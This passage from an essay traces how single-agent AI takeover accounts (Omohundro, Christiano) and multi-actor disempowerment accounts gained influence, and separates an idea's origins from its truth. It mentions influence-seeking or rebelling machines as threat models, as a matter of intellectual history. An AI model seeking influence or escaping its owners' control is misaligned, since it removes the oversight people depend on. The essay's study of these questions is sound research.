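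Many-actor accounts have since borrowed from the single-agent account too. Christiano's influence-seeking machines behave much like Omohundro's chess robot, except that there are many of them and none has to be far ahead of the others. Critch and Kulveit's group went further and described disasters that don't require any machine to rebel. If reusing a rival's ideas helps an account spread, the many-actor accounts have recently had this advantage as well.

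The explanations that best fit the early years are that the account gave technical people a problem they could start on and that its supporters found a use for the other accounts. Institutions and money better explain how it kept its influence. This judgement rests on only four accounts with overlapping histories, and it is easy to find a story that fits so few cases. The same few people also wrote the arguments, chose the research problems and founded the institutes, so nobody can cleanly separate the causes.

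### Origins and truth

The reasons the single-agent account gained more hold don't settle whether it is true. If people adopted it because it gave mathematicians something to do, they would have adopted it just as readily had it been false, so its popularity would be poor evidence in its favour. But a critic who wanted to refute it would still have to show which of its four steps fails.

The same reasoning applies to its opponents. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* suggests that closeness to the newest systems and a different working culture may help explain why company researchers take runaway improvement seriously and academics don't. Either group could be holding its view regardless of the evidence. If essays on a reading list influenced the vote at the 2026 meeting, the growing worry about people seizing power needs the same caution.

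An idea's history is useful for finding neglected questions. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, experts gave "other scenarios" a median probability of 20 per cent, higher than for any of the five disasters they had been discussing for years. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and most of these had never been discussed publicly.

A respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than slow damage to society. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, likewise want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how people build AI into their institutions. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a related complaint, from the journal issue that published both the Ahmed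 and Gebru papers, that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say about the industry's power.

Researchers who start with one machine and its owners naturally ask whether the machine will obey. They have less reason to ask who the owners are, or what everyone else will live on. Drexler asked in 1986 what would happen to citizens whose government no longer needed their work, and Kulveit and colleagues seem to have rediscovered the question in 2025.
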